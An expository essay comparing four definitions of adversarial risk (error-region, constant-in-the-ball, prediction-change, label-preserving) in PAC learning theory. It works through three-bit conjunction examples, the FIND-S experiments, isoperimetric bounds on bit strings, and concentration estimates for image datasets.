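# Competing definitions of adversarial risk and how they change what can be robustly learned

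## What the definitions measure, with a three-bit example

Adversarial risk is the probability that a classifier fails when an opponent may alter each input slightly. Interest in it grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed by a small, carefully chosen amount to make a model misclassify them. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in 2013. One of their networks recognised a photograph of a school bus, then labelled it an ostrich after a change invisible to the human eye. Battista Biggio and colleagues independently found the same weakness with handwritten digits. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, traces the idea back further, to work on spam filters from 2004 onwards. Researchers call such attacks evasion attacks because they happen after training, unlike poisoning attacks, which corrupt the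 training data.

Image classifiers are still vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares ordinary models with 186 models trained specifically to resist them. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten categories, the most robust model classifies 93.6% of untouched images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks, which may shift each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of untouched images correctly, so even this partial protection comes with lower accuracy on untouched images.

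The 75.28% figure follows the convention of comparing the model's answer on the altered image with the original image's label, which assumes that a ship with slightly different pixels is still a ship. That seems safe for CIFAR-10 but less so for handwritten digits because, as Gourdeau points out, someone could easily turn a 3 into an 8. When a small alteration can change what the input really is, researchers disagree about what counts as a failure. At least four definitions are in use, and the choice among them can decide which of two classifiers is more robust. The disagreement is easiest to study when we can write down the true label of every possible input, and computational learning theory provides such settings.

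### Learning from labelled examples

The usual framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It starts from a set of possible inputs and a target concept c, a function that gives the true label, 0 or 1, of every input. A learning algorithm receives m random inputs from some distribution D, each with its label c(x). It returns a hypothesis h, which is its own function from inputs to labels. The error of h is the chance that h and c disagree on a fresh input x from the same distribution:

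err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)]

A finite sample rarely determines the target exactly, and occasionally it is so unrepresentative that the learner gets very little from it. PAC learning therefore allows some error, up to an accuracy parameter ε, and some chance of exceeding that error, up to a confidence parameter δ. A class of concepts is PAC learnable if a single algorithm, for every concept c in the class, every distribution D and every ε and δ, returns a hypothesis with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples the algorithm needs is its sample complexity. Learning is statistically efficient when the sample complexity is at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the input length n and the size of the target's description, so it may grow like n² or n³ but not like 2ⁿ.

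This guarantee is distribution-free, meaning it holds for any distribution D as long as training and test inputs both come from it. The hypothesis need not belong to the class that contains c, and one of the hypotheses in the example below lies outside that class.

For a finite set H of hypotheses, a short calculation shows how many examples are enough. Suppose that the learner always returns a hypothesis that agrees with its entire sample. A hypothesis with error above ε agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It agrees with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that at least one such bad hypothesis survives the whole sample is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εm), and this is no larger than δ once

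m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) adapts the scheme to an adversary with two changes. It lets D range over a chosen family of distributions, which may or may not include all of them, and it replaces err(h) with an adversarial risk. What can be robustly learned then depends on which adversarial risk is used.

### Bit strings and a simple learner

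Strings of n bits are the easiest inputs to reason about. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ, so 110 and 011 are at distance 2. An adversary with perturbation budget ρ may flip up to ρ bits of an input x. The ball B(x) is the set of strings the adversary can reach, including x itself. With three bits and a budget of 1, the ball around 111 is {111, 011, 101, 110}. Under the uniform distribution, all 2ⁿ strings are equally likely.

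A monotone conjunction is a function that outputs 1 exactly when every bit in some chosen set is 1. For example, a filter might flag a message only if it has all of several suspicious features. "Monotone" means that the function never requires a bit to be 0. There are 2ⁿ − 1 such functions on n bits, excluding the conjunction of no bits.

The standard learner for this class goes by the name FIND-S, after Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook. Valiant had already used it in 1984 without naming it, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, trace its roots to 1957 at the latest. It works like this:

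1. Start with the conjunction of all n variables.
2. Go through the examples one by one. Skip every negative example (label 0). At every positive example (label 1), drop each variable whose bit is 0 in that example.
3. Return the conjunction of the variables that remain.

The inputs have five bits, and the target is x1 AND x2 AND x3. The hypothesis starts as the conjunction of all five variables. The positive example 11101 removes x4. The example 01111 is negative, so the hypothesis doesn't change. The positive example 11110 removes x5, and the hypothesis now equals the target.

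FIND-S never drops a variable that belongs to the target, because such a variable is 1 in every positive example. Its hypothesis therefore contains all the target's variables and possibly some superfluous ones, and its only possible error is to output 0 where the true label is 1. The hypothesis also agrees with every example in the sample, so the bound above applies. For n = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 7,232 examples, the sample size that Diochnos and colleagues used in their experiments.

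But h can have low error without resembling c. Under the uniform distribution, only about one input in a million is a positive example of a target with 20 variables. When Diochnos and colleagues ran FIND-S on targets of that size or larger, the sample almost never held a positive example, and the algorithm almost always returned the conjunction of all 100 variables it started with. The PAC guarantee still holds, since h and c both output 0 on nearly every string. But an adversary who can modify inputs may be able to turn them into the rare strings where h and c differ, and whether that should count against h depends on the definition of failure.

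### Four formulas for failure

Fix a target c, a hypothesis h and a budget ρ, and let x be a random input from D. The four risks are:

- error-region risk = Pr[some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z)]
- constant-in-the-ball risk = Pr[some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x)]
- prediction-change risk = Pr[some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ h(x)]
- label-preserving risk = Pr[some z in B(x) has c(z) = c(x) and h(z) ≠ c(x)]

Error-region, constant-in-the-ball and prediction-change risk differ only in what they compare h(z) with. Error-region risk uses the true label of the altered input, and constant-in-the-ball risk uses the true label of the original input. Prediction-change risk uses the classifier's own answer on the original input, so the true label does not appear in its formula. Label-preserving risk uses the true label of the original input, like constant-in-the-ball risk, but excludes alterations that change the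 true label.

With a budget of zero, the ball contains only x, so error-region, constant-in-the-ball and label-preserving risk all equal the ordinary error err(h). Prediction-change risk is zero for every classifier, however inaccurate.

All four formulas depend only on whether a harmful z exists. Diochnos and colleagues point out that finding such a z might be computationally infeasible, and that the definitions in effect give the adversary full access to h, c and D. A real attacker who keeps to the budget could therefore do worse than these numbers, but never better.

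The terminology is inconsistent. Gourdeau and colleagues complain that authors sometimes use the same term for different notions, and authors use different terms for the same notion at least as often. Gourdeau and colleagues call error-region risk "exact in the ball". Diochnos and colleagues call constant-in-the-ball risk "corrupted instance" risk, while recent papers tend to use "robust risk". Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, uses "robust risk" this way, but replaces the ball with an arbitrary set of permitted alterations for each input. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, also use "robust risk" for constant-in-the-ball risk, and they call prediction-change risk "boundary volume". Their inputs are points in ordinary space, where prediction-change risk is the probability that a random point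 lies within a given distance of the classifier's decision boundary.

Label-preserving risk comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), in which Suggala, Prasad and colleagues replace the target concept with a reference classifier. For images, this is the human visual system. An alteration counts as adversarial only if the reference classifier gives the altered input the same label as the original. Their formula also subtracts the errors that h makes without any adversary, because they count an input that h already misclassifies as an ordinary mistake. Diochnos and colleagues define a similar quantity, "strong" adversarial risk, which requires h(z) to differ from both c(x) and c(z). With only two labels, this is the same as the label-preserving formula above, because c(x) and c(z) must be equal if h(z) differs from both. With three or more labels, the two definitions can differ.

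### Counting on three bits

Let the target be c = x1 AND x2 AND x3, let the inputs be uniform over the eight strings of three bits, and let the adversary flip at most one bit. Each string has probability 1/8, so each risk is just a count of strings divided by eight. (Additional bits would not change any of the numbers, because flipping a bit that neither c nor h depends on makes no difference.)

The three hypotheses to compare are the target itself, the function that always outputs 0, and x1 AND x2. The always-0 function is wrong only at 111, and x1 AND x2 is wrong only at 110, where it outputs 1 and the target outputs 0. Both have an ordinary error of 1/8, so ordinary accuracy does not distinguish them.

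The first case is h = c. No string z has h(z) ≠ c(z), so the error-region risk is 0. The constant-in-the-ball risk is the fraction of strings x whose ball contains a string with a different label. Any flip changes the label of 111, and one flip turns 011, 101 or 110 into 111. No single flip changes the label of the other four strings, which have at least two zeros. The risk is therefore 4/8 = 1/2. The prediction-change risk is also 1/2, because h(x) = c(x) for every x. The label-preserving risk is 0, because h is correct at every z.

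Now let h be the function that always outputs 0. It disagrees with c only at 111, so an input counts towards error-region risk if its ball contains 111. This holds for 111 and its three neighbours, so the risk is 4/8 = 1/2. Under constant-in-the-ball risk, an input counts if its true label is 1, since h outputs 0 throughout its ball. Only 111 has that label, so the risk is 1/8. The prediction-change risk is 0 because the prediction never changes. The label-preserving risk is 1/8 because h misclassifies only 111, and does so without any perturbation.

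For h = x1 AND x2, the counting is more complicated. The table below lists, for each input, one string z in its ball that makes the input count as a failure. A dash means the ball contains no such string.

| x | c(x) | h(x) | Error-region | Constant-in-the-ball | Prediction-change | Label-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
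| 100 | 0 | 0 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | – | 111 | 111 | – |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | – | 111 | 111 | – |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 110 | 110 | 010 | 110 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 110 | 011 | 011 | – |

The definitions disagree most clearly in the row for 011. The adversary flips the first bit and produces 111, whose true label is 1, and h correctly answers 1. This is a failure under constant-in-the-ball and prediction-change risk because the answer is no longer 0. It is not a failure under error-region risk, because the answer is correct, or under label-preserving risk, because the true label has changed.

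Adding up the columns and putting the three hypotheses side by side gives:

| Hypothesis | Ordinary error | Error-region | Constant-in-the-ball | Prediction-change | Label-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = c | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| always 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| x1 AND x2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

The ranking of the three hypotheses changes between columns. By error-region or label-preserving risk, the target is best, with a risk of zero. By constant-in-the-ball or prediction-change risk, the function that ignores its input is best and the target comes second. Half of all inputs are one bit flip away from an input with a different true label. A classifier that is correct on both inputs must change its prediction between them, and constant-in-the-ball and prediction-change risk both count that change as a failure.

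The same thing happens with more than three bits. Gourdeau shows that under the uniform distribution, when the adversary may flip one bit, a target conjunction of k variables has a constant-in-the-ball risk of (k + 1)/2^k with respect to itself. The always-0 function has a risk of 1/2^k. The target's risk is therefore k + 1 times higher for every k, although both risks are tiny for long conjunctions.

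The gap widens as the adversary's budget grows. With two bit flips, the target's constant-in-the-ball risk rises from 1/2 to 7/8, and with three it reaches 1, while the always-0 function stays at 1/8. Under error-region risk, the always-0 function's risk rises from 1/2 to 7/8 to 1, and the target stays at 0. Gourdeau states that, in general, once the budget covers the whole space, a constant function has the least constant-in-the-ball risk and the target has the least error-region risk.

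Suggala and colleagues subtract ordinary errors from adversarial risk, which would change the label-preserving values in the last column to 0, 0 and 1/4. The always-0 function would then tie with the target. Their learner minimises the ordinary error plus a weighted adversarial risk, so they don't use the corrected risk alone, where this tie would look like a defect. With a weight of 1, the sums are the values in the table, 0, 1/8 and 3/8.

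### When the definitions agree

Much of the literature switches between these definitions without comment, often harmlessly, because they all give the same number when two conditions identified by Diochnos and colleagues hold. The first is that h is correct on unaltered inputs, so h(x) = c(x). The second, which they call "truth proximity", is that the true label is constant in every ball, so c(z) = c(x) for every z the adversary can reach.

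If the true label is constant in every ball, then c(z) = c(x), so "h(z) ≠ c(z)" and "h(z) ≠ c(x)" are the same event, and the extra requirement in label-preserving risk always holds. Error-region, constant-in-the-ball and label-preserving risk are therefore equal, whether or not h is accurate. If h is also correct on unaltered inputs, then h(x) = c(x), and prediction-change risk equals the other three. Both conditions need to hold only for inputs that the distribution can produce.

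The three-bit functions illustrate this under a different distribution. Suppose the inputs are uniform over the four strings with at most one 1, which are 000, 100, 010 and 001. One flip cannot turn any of them into 111, so the true label is 0 throughout every ball. The hypothesis x1 AND x2 is right on all four strings but wrong at 110, which the adversary can reach from 100 and 010. All four risks therefore equal 1/2.

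Photographs of well-separated objects come close to meeting the truth-proximity condition if the permitted change is too small for people to notice. Small shortfalls in accuracy on unaltered inputs do little damage. Lange and colleagues note that constant-in-the-ball risk is at most prediction-change risk plus ordinary error, so for an accurate classifier a bound on prediction changes is nearly as good as a bound on constant-in-the-ball risk. In the three-bit table, the always-0 function meets this limit exactly, since 1/8 = 0 + 1/8. Label-preserving risk can never exceed error-region risk or constant-in-the-ball risk, because any z that counts towards it counts towards both.

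No such inequality links error-region risk and constant-in-the-ball risk. Gourdeau and colleagues call the two "in general incomparable", and they can differ by as much as 1. For example, if the target is still x1 AND x2 AND x3, the budget is still one bit, and the distribution always produces 110, then the adversary can turn 110, whose true label is 0, into 111, whose true label is 1. The target itself has error-region risk 0 and constant-in-the-ball risk 1, while the always-0 function has error-region risk 1 and constant-in-the-ball risk 0. Both functions classify the unaltered input correctly.

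## The case for comparing with the truth at the altered input

When the distribution always produces 110, the target x1 AND x2 AND x3 has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1, even though it labels every string correctly. Supporters of error-region risk see this as a sign that constant-in-the-ball risk measures the wrong thing. They think an altered input z should count as an adversarial example only if the classifier mislabels z.

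Diochnos and colleagues use error-region risk by default because only the condition h(z) ≠ c(z) guarantees that the classifier is wrong about z, the input it receives. A change of prediction does not guarantee this, since the classifier may have been wrong about x and right about z, or right both times because the true label changed. Comparing h(z) with c(x) rules out the first possibility but not the second.

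Gourdeau and colleagues distinguish two meanings of robustness. Error-region risk measures how faithful the hypothesis is to the target, and constant-in-the-ball risk measures how sensitive the hypothesis's output is to corrupted inputs. In 2019 they preferred error-region risk because they wanted the adversary's power to come from finding places where the hypothesis and target differ. Their reason in the 2021 journal version is more modest: researchers already understand constant-in-the-ball risk much better. They consider error-region risk more relevant when a lot of probability may lie near the boundary between the two labels and the goal is to be right about the target.

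Error-region risk also has the convenient property that the target c always minimises it. The target's risk is 0 for every distribution and budget, because no string z has c(z) ≠ c(z). Other functions can tie with the target only if they differ from it solely at strings the adversary cannot reach. A learner that finds the target exactly is therefore safe against an adversary with any budget.

Under constant-in-the-ball risk, there may be no hypothesis with risk 0. One exists only if no ball around an input labelled 0 meets a ball around an input labelled 1. If the balls around the possible inputs overlap in one connected chain, a risk of 0 is possible only when the target is constant.

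Not everyone counts the property as an advantage. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, remark that the error-region definition makes sense only for imperfect classifiers, since a perfect one has no adversarial examples under it. The definition's supporters consider that the right result for a perfect classifier.

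### Parity functions

The clearest example in their favour is a parity function, which outputs 1 if a chosen set of positions in a bit string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. If the chosen positions are 1, 2 and 4, the string 1011 has two 1s in them, so its label is 0. Flipping the second bit gives 1111, which has three, so the label becomes 1.

Flipping any one of the chosen bits changes the label, so every ball of radius 1 contains a string whose true label differs from the centre's. The target's constant-in-the-ball risk against itself is therefore 1, the highest possible, under any distribution. Under the uniform distribution, the function that always outputs 0 has a risk of only 1/2, because half of all strings have label 0. A learner that minimised constant-in-the-ball risk would choose this constant function over the target. Under error-region risk, the target has risk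 0 and the constant function has risk 1, since every string is at most one flip away from a string with label 1.

Parity functions are also easy to learn. A learner that can ask for the label of any string needs n questions, one for each string with a single 1, because the label shows whether that position belongs to the set. Random examples are enough too. Under the uniform distribution, two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so a parity function with an ordinary error below 1/2 must be the target itself and has an error-region risk of 0 for any budget. Gourdeau and colleagues note that parities can be learned robustly and efficiently under all log-Lipschitz distributions, in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor.

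Functions milder than parity have the same problem. This matters because people who use constant-in-the-ball risk for photographs never meant it for functions whose label changes with every bit flip. A decision list is a chain of rules such as "if x1 is 1, output 0; otherwise, if x2 is 1, output 1; otherwise...". Whenever x2 is 1, flipping x1 changes the label. Under the uniform distribution, x2 is 1 for half of all inputs, so even when the list is both the hypothesis and the true function, its constant-in-the-ball risk is at least 1/2 with a single flip.

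### How many flips a learned conjunction can take

Parity shows how the definitions treat a target. Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on learned hypotheses, using monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution. They computed the risk at a fixed budget and the average distance to failure, which is the average number of bits the adversary must flip before an input counts as a failure. Here |h| and |c| are the numbers of variables in the hypothesis and the target.

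Prediction-change risk has an exact formula. For a budget r of at least 1, it is

2^(−|h|) · [C(|h|, 0) + C(|h|, 1) + … + C(|h|, r)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. To see why, consider an input with i zeros among the variables of h. If i is at least 1, then h outputs 0, and the adversary must turn all i zeros into ones to change the prediction. If i is 0, then h outputs 1, and one flip is enough. So with a budget of r, the inputs that fail are those with at most r zeros among these variables. For |h| = 3 and r = 1 the formula gives (1 + 3)/8 = 1/2, which matches the three-bit table.

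The average distances to failure are:

- prediction change: exactly |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|)
- constant-in-the-ball: between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2
- error-region: between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and min(|h|, |c|) + 1 if h differs from c, and infinite if h = c

For prediction change and constant-in-the-ball, the distance the adversary must move an input grows with the length of the hypothesis, however long the target is. When the conjunctions are long, almost every input has label 0, so the adversary has to make h output 1 by switching on every variable in h, about half of which are already on in a random input. For error-region risk, the adversary only needs a string where h and c differ, which it can reach by satisfying the shorter conjunction while the longer one stays false.

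These distances come apart when the hypothesis is much longer than the target, and that is what FIND-S tends to produce. Suppose that there are 100 bits, the target has 20 variables, and the sample held no positive example, so the hypothesis is still the conjunction of all 100 variables. The following figures come from counting strings directly:

| Definition | Risk with 10 flips | Average flips to failure |
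|---|---|---|
| Error-region | about 59% | about 10 |
| Constant-in-the-ball | about 1 in a million | about 50 |
| Prediction-change | about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | about 50 |

For example, the conjunction could be a filter that should flag any message with 20 particular suspicious features, while the learned filter requires 100 features before it flags anything. An adversary who adds about ten features to a typical message can produce one that should be flagged but that the learned filter lets through. Constant-in-the-ball risk counts the answer "harmless" as correct because the original message was harmless, and only error-region risk counts it as an error.

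Diochnos and colleagues confirmed the pattern by experiment. They chose 30 target sizes between 1 and 100 variables and ran FIND-S 500 times for each size on 100-bit inputs. Each run used a new random target and 7,232 new examples, and they then attacked the resulting hypothesis on 10,000 further inputs.

For every target of 20 or more variables, the average distance to failure was about 50 flips under both prediction change and constant-in-the-ball. Under error-region it was about |c|/2, so about 10 flips for a target of 20 variables and 25 for a target of 50. The gap shrinks as the target grows and almost disappears at 99 variables. These differences don't show up in ordinary error, which averaged less than one in ten thousand for every target size from 14 to 99.

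Short targets led to the opposite disagreement. With eight variables or fewer, FIND-S found the target exactly in every run because the sample contained plenty of positive examples, so the error-region distance is infinite. (For eight variables, one input in 256 is positive, or about 28 in a sample of 7,232.) But by the formula above, the prediction-change distance for eight variables is only about 4, and the constant-in-the-ball distance is the same because h = c. By these two measures, the filter that almost never flags anything is therefore about twelve times as robust as the correct one.

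In nearly all the failures of the long hypothesis, the adversary has changed the true label from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks an attack must not change the true label would not count these failures. The experiment therefore shows that the error-region definition catches real mistakes that the other definitions miss, but not that every such mistake should be called an "adversarial example".

The size of the gap also depends on the learner. Diochnos and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Swapping Algorithm, which comes from Leslie Valiant's work on evolution as a form of learning. The algorithm keeps one conjunction at a time. At each step it tests the conjunctions it can make by adding, dropping or exchanging a variable, and moves to one that performs better on a sample, if any does. For an allowed error of 0.01, its conjunction needs at most eight variables, because a conjunction of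 that length can always come within that error.

The hypothesis is therefore never longer than the target, so min(|h|, |c|) equals |h|. All three distances are now close to |h|/2, or about 4 flips. They are almost equal for targets of 20 or more variables, and the error-region distance differs slightly from the other two for targets of 9 to 19 variables. For longer targets, the short hypothesis outputs 1 too often instead of too rarely, and an adversary who turns on the hypothesis's eight variables changes the prediction and produces a mistake. Even by error-region distance, FIND-S does at least as well as the Swapping Algorithm throughout, and usually much better.

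### Why a small error region is close to everything

So far the distances have depended on the particular hypothesis. Error-region risk also allows statements about every imperfect classifier, because it depends only on the set of inputs where h and c disagree and how much of the input space lies near it.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) took this view, without naming the definition, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*). They trained a neural network to classify points in 500 dimensions by which of two concentric spheres they were on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on another 20 million. They then searched for errors near test points while staying on the same sphere, so that the true label could not change. On the inner sphere,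 the nearest error they found was on average only 0.18 away, whereas the two closest points among 10,000 random ones were 1.25 apart.

They also proved that this had to happen. For a given error rate, the errors are on average furthest from a random point when they form a cap around one pole of the sphere. But in high dimensions nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so even a cap with little area reaches almost that far. The average distance to the nearest error is then at most about

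Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where μ is the error rate, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has accumulated probability p. In 500 dimensions this gives about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 for one in ten million. Reducing errors by a factor of 100,000 only slightly more than doubles the distance.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures, and all of them came close to this limit. A network can become much more robust on this dataset only by making far fewer errors. A simple network whose form suited the problem, trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points, learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. The same network trained on a million points still had adversarial examples, although its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰.

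Diochnos and colleagues proved the corresponding result for bit strings under the uniform distribution. Their argument goes as follows.

1. Let E be the error region, the set of strings where h and c disagree. Its probability is the ordinary error μ.
2. A string counts towards the error-region risk for budget r exactly when at most r flips lead from it into E. The risk is therefore the probability of E together with all strings within r flips of it. Call this larger set the expansion of E.
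3. Some sets expand more slowly than others. The isoperimetric inequality for bit strings, which Lawrence Harper proved in 1966 and R. G. Nigmatullin refined in 1967, identifies the slowest. They are Hamming balls, such as the set of all strings with at most k ones.
4. Applying this inequality one flip at a time shows that E expands at least as fast as a Hamming ball with the same probability. After r flips, the ball of strings with at most k ones has become the ball of strings with at most k + r ones.
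5. Under the uniform distribution, the number of ones in a long string follows a bell curve with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. It only remains to ask how many extra ones the ball needs to take in a given share of this curve.

The answer, for large n, is that an error of μ grows to a risk of at least μ′ once the budget reaches

r ≈ √n · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)) / 2

A ball with probability 0.01 ends 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. To reach a probability of 0.5, it must grow to the mean, which takes about 1.17√n flips. To reach 0.99, it must grow to 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which takes about 2.34√n flips in total.

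For n = 10,000, the mean is 5,000 ones and the standard deviation is 50. The ball with probability 0.01 consists of the strings with at most about 4,884 ones. An adversary who can flip 117 bits (1.2% of them) can therefore make any classifier with a 1% error fail on half of all inputs, and 234 flips (2.3%) are enough for 99% of inputs. Diochnos and colleagues checked these constants by direct calculation for n = 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They also proved slightly weaker bounds, 1.52√n and 3.04√n, that hold for every n without approximation.

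The number of flips the adversary needs grows with √n, so the share of bits it must flip shrinks as inputs get longer. With an error of 1%, reaching an error from half of all inputs takes about 12% of the bits when n = 100, but only about 0.12% when n is a million. Better accuracy helps surprisingly little. When n = 10,000, cutting the error from 1% to one in a million only roughly doubles the number of flips needed, to about 238.

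The formula describes the best error region a classifier could have, and real hypotheses can be much worse. The 100-variable hypothesis from the FIND-S example has an error of about one in a million on strings of 100 bits. With the best error region of that size, an adversary would need about 24 flips per input to make half of all inputs fail, but for this hypothesis 10 flips are enough to make 59% fail.

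The argument does not apply to a classifier with no errors, because its error region is empty and cannot expand. Under error-region risk and the uniform distribution, defending against √n flips therefore requires learning the target almost exactly, which is why the number of examples is such a hard constraint for some classes.

### What the bound leaves open about natural data

The argument relies on the uniform distribution, which natural data do not resemble. Random pixels almost never form a photograph. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds, like others of this kind, do not cover the distributions that produce images or voices. Such bounds depend on concentration of measure, which means that most of the probability lies close to every set that is not too small. Researchers can test whether this property holds for images.

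In a first attempt with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of images that contained 1% of the data but was on average 6.59 away from a random digit. They also trained an ordinary neural network, which had a similar error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest error was on average only 1.3 away. The geometry of the data would therefore allow a far more robust classifier with the same accuracy.

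Later work measured this more systematically by searching for a set that contains a given share of the images, such as 5%, and has as few other images as possible near it. If even the best such set has many images near it, then every classifier with a 5% error must have a high error-region risk. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) compared the resulting estimates with the success of attacks on a network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained to resist them. For MNIST, the estimated lowest achievable risk was 8.28%, close to the network's 10.70% risk under attack. For CIFAR-10, the estimate was 29.21%, and the network's risk under attack was 52.96%.

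Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found much better sets by searching only half-spaces, each made up of all the points on one side of a flat boundary. On artificial data where the exact answer is 84.13%, their method gave 84.18%. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to shift by up to 8/255, they found a set containing about 5.2% of the images that grew to only 6.28%. The earlier method's best set had grown from 5.94% to 18.13%.

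A classifier whose errors formed this set would have an error-region risk of about 6.3%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has an ordinary error of 6.4%, but it fails on almost a quarter of images at the same budget. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not an important reason why existing image classifiers are vulnerable. However, their result concerns what is possible, not what a learner can find, since building their hypothetical classifier would require knowing the true label of every image first.

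The search also ignores labels, because it accepts any set of images as a possible error region. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that labels are essential for working out how robust a classifier could be.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect natural images to differ from uniform bit strings. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data lie mostly within a small part of the input space. Human vision handles small changes to images well, which suggests that natural images do lie in such a part.

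Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this on three image datasets at several resolutions. The volume that each class occupied shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. When they put their estimates into a related bound for prediction changes, the minimum probability of attack came out negative, so the bound was uninformative.

Attacks still became easier at higher resolutions. In one experiment, a classifier that used CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, had to tell apart 15 kinds of vegetable seed. At 64 × 64 pixels, an average squared change of 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ per pixel value was enough to fool it on 90% of images. At 400 × 400 pixels the figure was 1.73 × 10⁻⁷, about ten times smaller. The theory of concentration predicts this trend, but its assumptions fail for these images, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open. The isoperimetric bound is a theorem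 about uniform bit strings, so it does not establish why image classifiers fail.

### The missing labels

The main practical objection to error-region risk is that nobody can compute it from a labelled sample. Suppose the sample contains the string 111 with label 1, and the hypothesis is x1 AND x2. If the adversary flips the third bit, the hypothesis outputs 1 at 110. This output is wrong if the target is x1 AND x2 AND x3 but correct if the target is x1 AND x2, and the labelled example is consistent with both targets. Constant-in-the-ball risk avoids this problem because it compares the output at 110 with the known label of 111.

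*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts the constant-in-the-ball definition because labels for perturbed points are usually missing, which it says makes error-region risk "typically not measurable." Many labels can be missing, since the ball around a single 100-bit example contains more than 79 million strings when five flips are allowed. In Gourdeau's comparison, this is the one clear disadvantage of error-region risk, which otherwise does better.

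Diochnos and colleagues reply that defining a quantity and estimating it are separate tasks. They accept that any of the definitions might serve as an approximation when the true label of z is unavailable. But they think the quantity to approximate is whether the classifier is wrong at z, and that a convenient substitute should not become the definition.

This reply holds for photographs with tiny alterations, where the two risks coincide and a labelled sample is enough to estimate both. But where the risks differ, the substitute can be badly wrong, and nothing in the sample shows this. By contrast, a fresh labelled sample gives an unbiased estimate of ordinary error, even though ordinary error also depends on inputs that nobody has seen.

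Gourdeau offers another answer, that error-region risk can be guaranteed without being measured. For example, when the target has at most eight variables, FIND-S almost always learns it exactly from 7,232 uniform examples. The error-region risk is then 0, even though nobody has checked any altered inputs. Gourdeau and colleagues prove their positive results similarly, by taking ordinary PAC learners and bounding their error-region risk in terms of their ordinary error.

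Counting gives a crude version of such a bound. Under the uniform distribution, each string in the error region is within one flip of n + 1 strings, including itself, so the error-region risk for a budget of 1 is at most n + 1 times the ordinary error. With 100 bits and an ordinary error of 0.01%, which can be checked on a labelled sample, the risk is at most 1.01%. With five flips the factor rises to 79 million and the bound is useless, so stronger guarantees have to use knowledge of the class of targets. Another option is to give the learner an oracle that supplies the missing labels.

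Constant-in-the-ball risk is not always computable either. On bit strings, a computer can in principle try every string in the ball. For real-valued inputs, the ball contains infinitely many points, and Gourdeau and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to evaluate either risk exactly without strong assumptions about the functions involved. In practice, researchers run attacks and report the failures they find, which gives only a lower bound on the risk.

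Error-region risk also requires a true label at every point the adversary can reach. Prescott and colleagues note that their definition does not apply when the same input can have different labels, as when two people read a scrawled digit differently. Constant-in-the-ball risk needs only pairs of inputs and labels, so it applies to such data without changes.

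## The case for keeping the original label throughout the ball

In some problems, an altered input has no true label apart from that of the original. Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, describe a company that decides from a file of performance measures whether an employee deserves a bonus. A manager or trade union with an interest in the outcome can round the reported working hours up or down, or exaggerate the employee's part in a project. The classifier receives only the altered file, but it should give the correct label for the original file, because the bonus is meant to reward the employee's actual work.

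Constant-in-the-ball risk fits problems where the classifier receives z, a corrupted copy of x, and has to recover c(x). In the model of Feige and colleagues, the corrupted copies may even belong to a different set from the originals, so c(z) may be undefined, and the error-region risk with it.

The problem can be modeled as a game in which the adversary sees x and picks z from a limited list of permitted alterations, and the learner sees z and predicts the label of x. The value of the game is the lowest expected error that the learner can guarantee. Two inputs with opposite labels conflict if the adversary can turn both into the same z, because any prediction at z is wrong for one of them. If the learner knows the distribution and may use any function, its best strategy is to accept errors on the least probable set of inputs that includes at least one side of every conflict. The value of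 the game is then the probability of that set.

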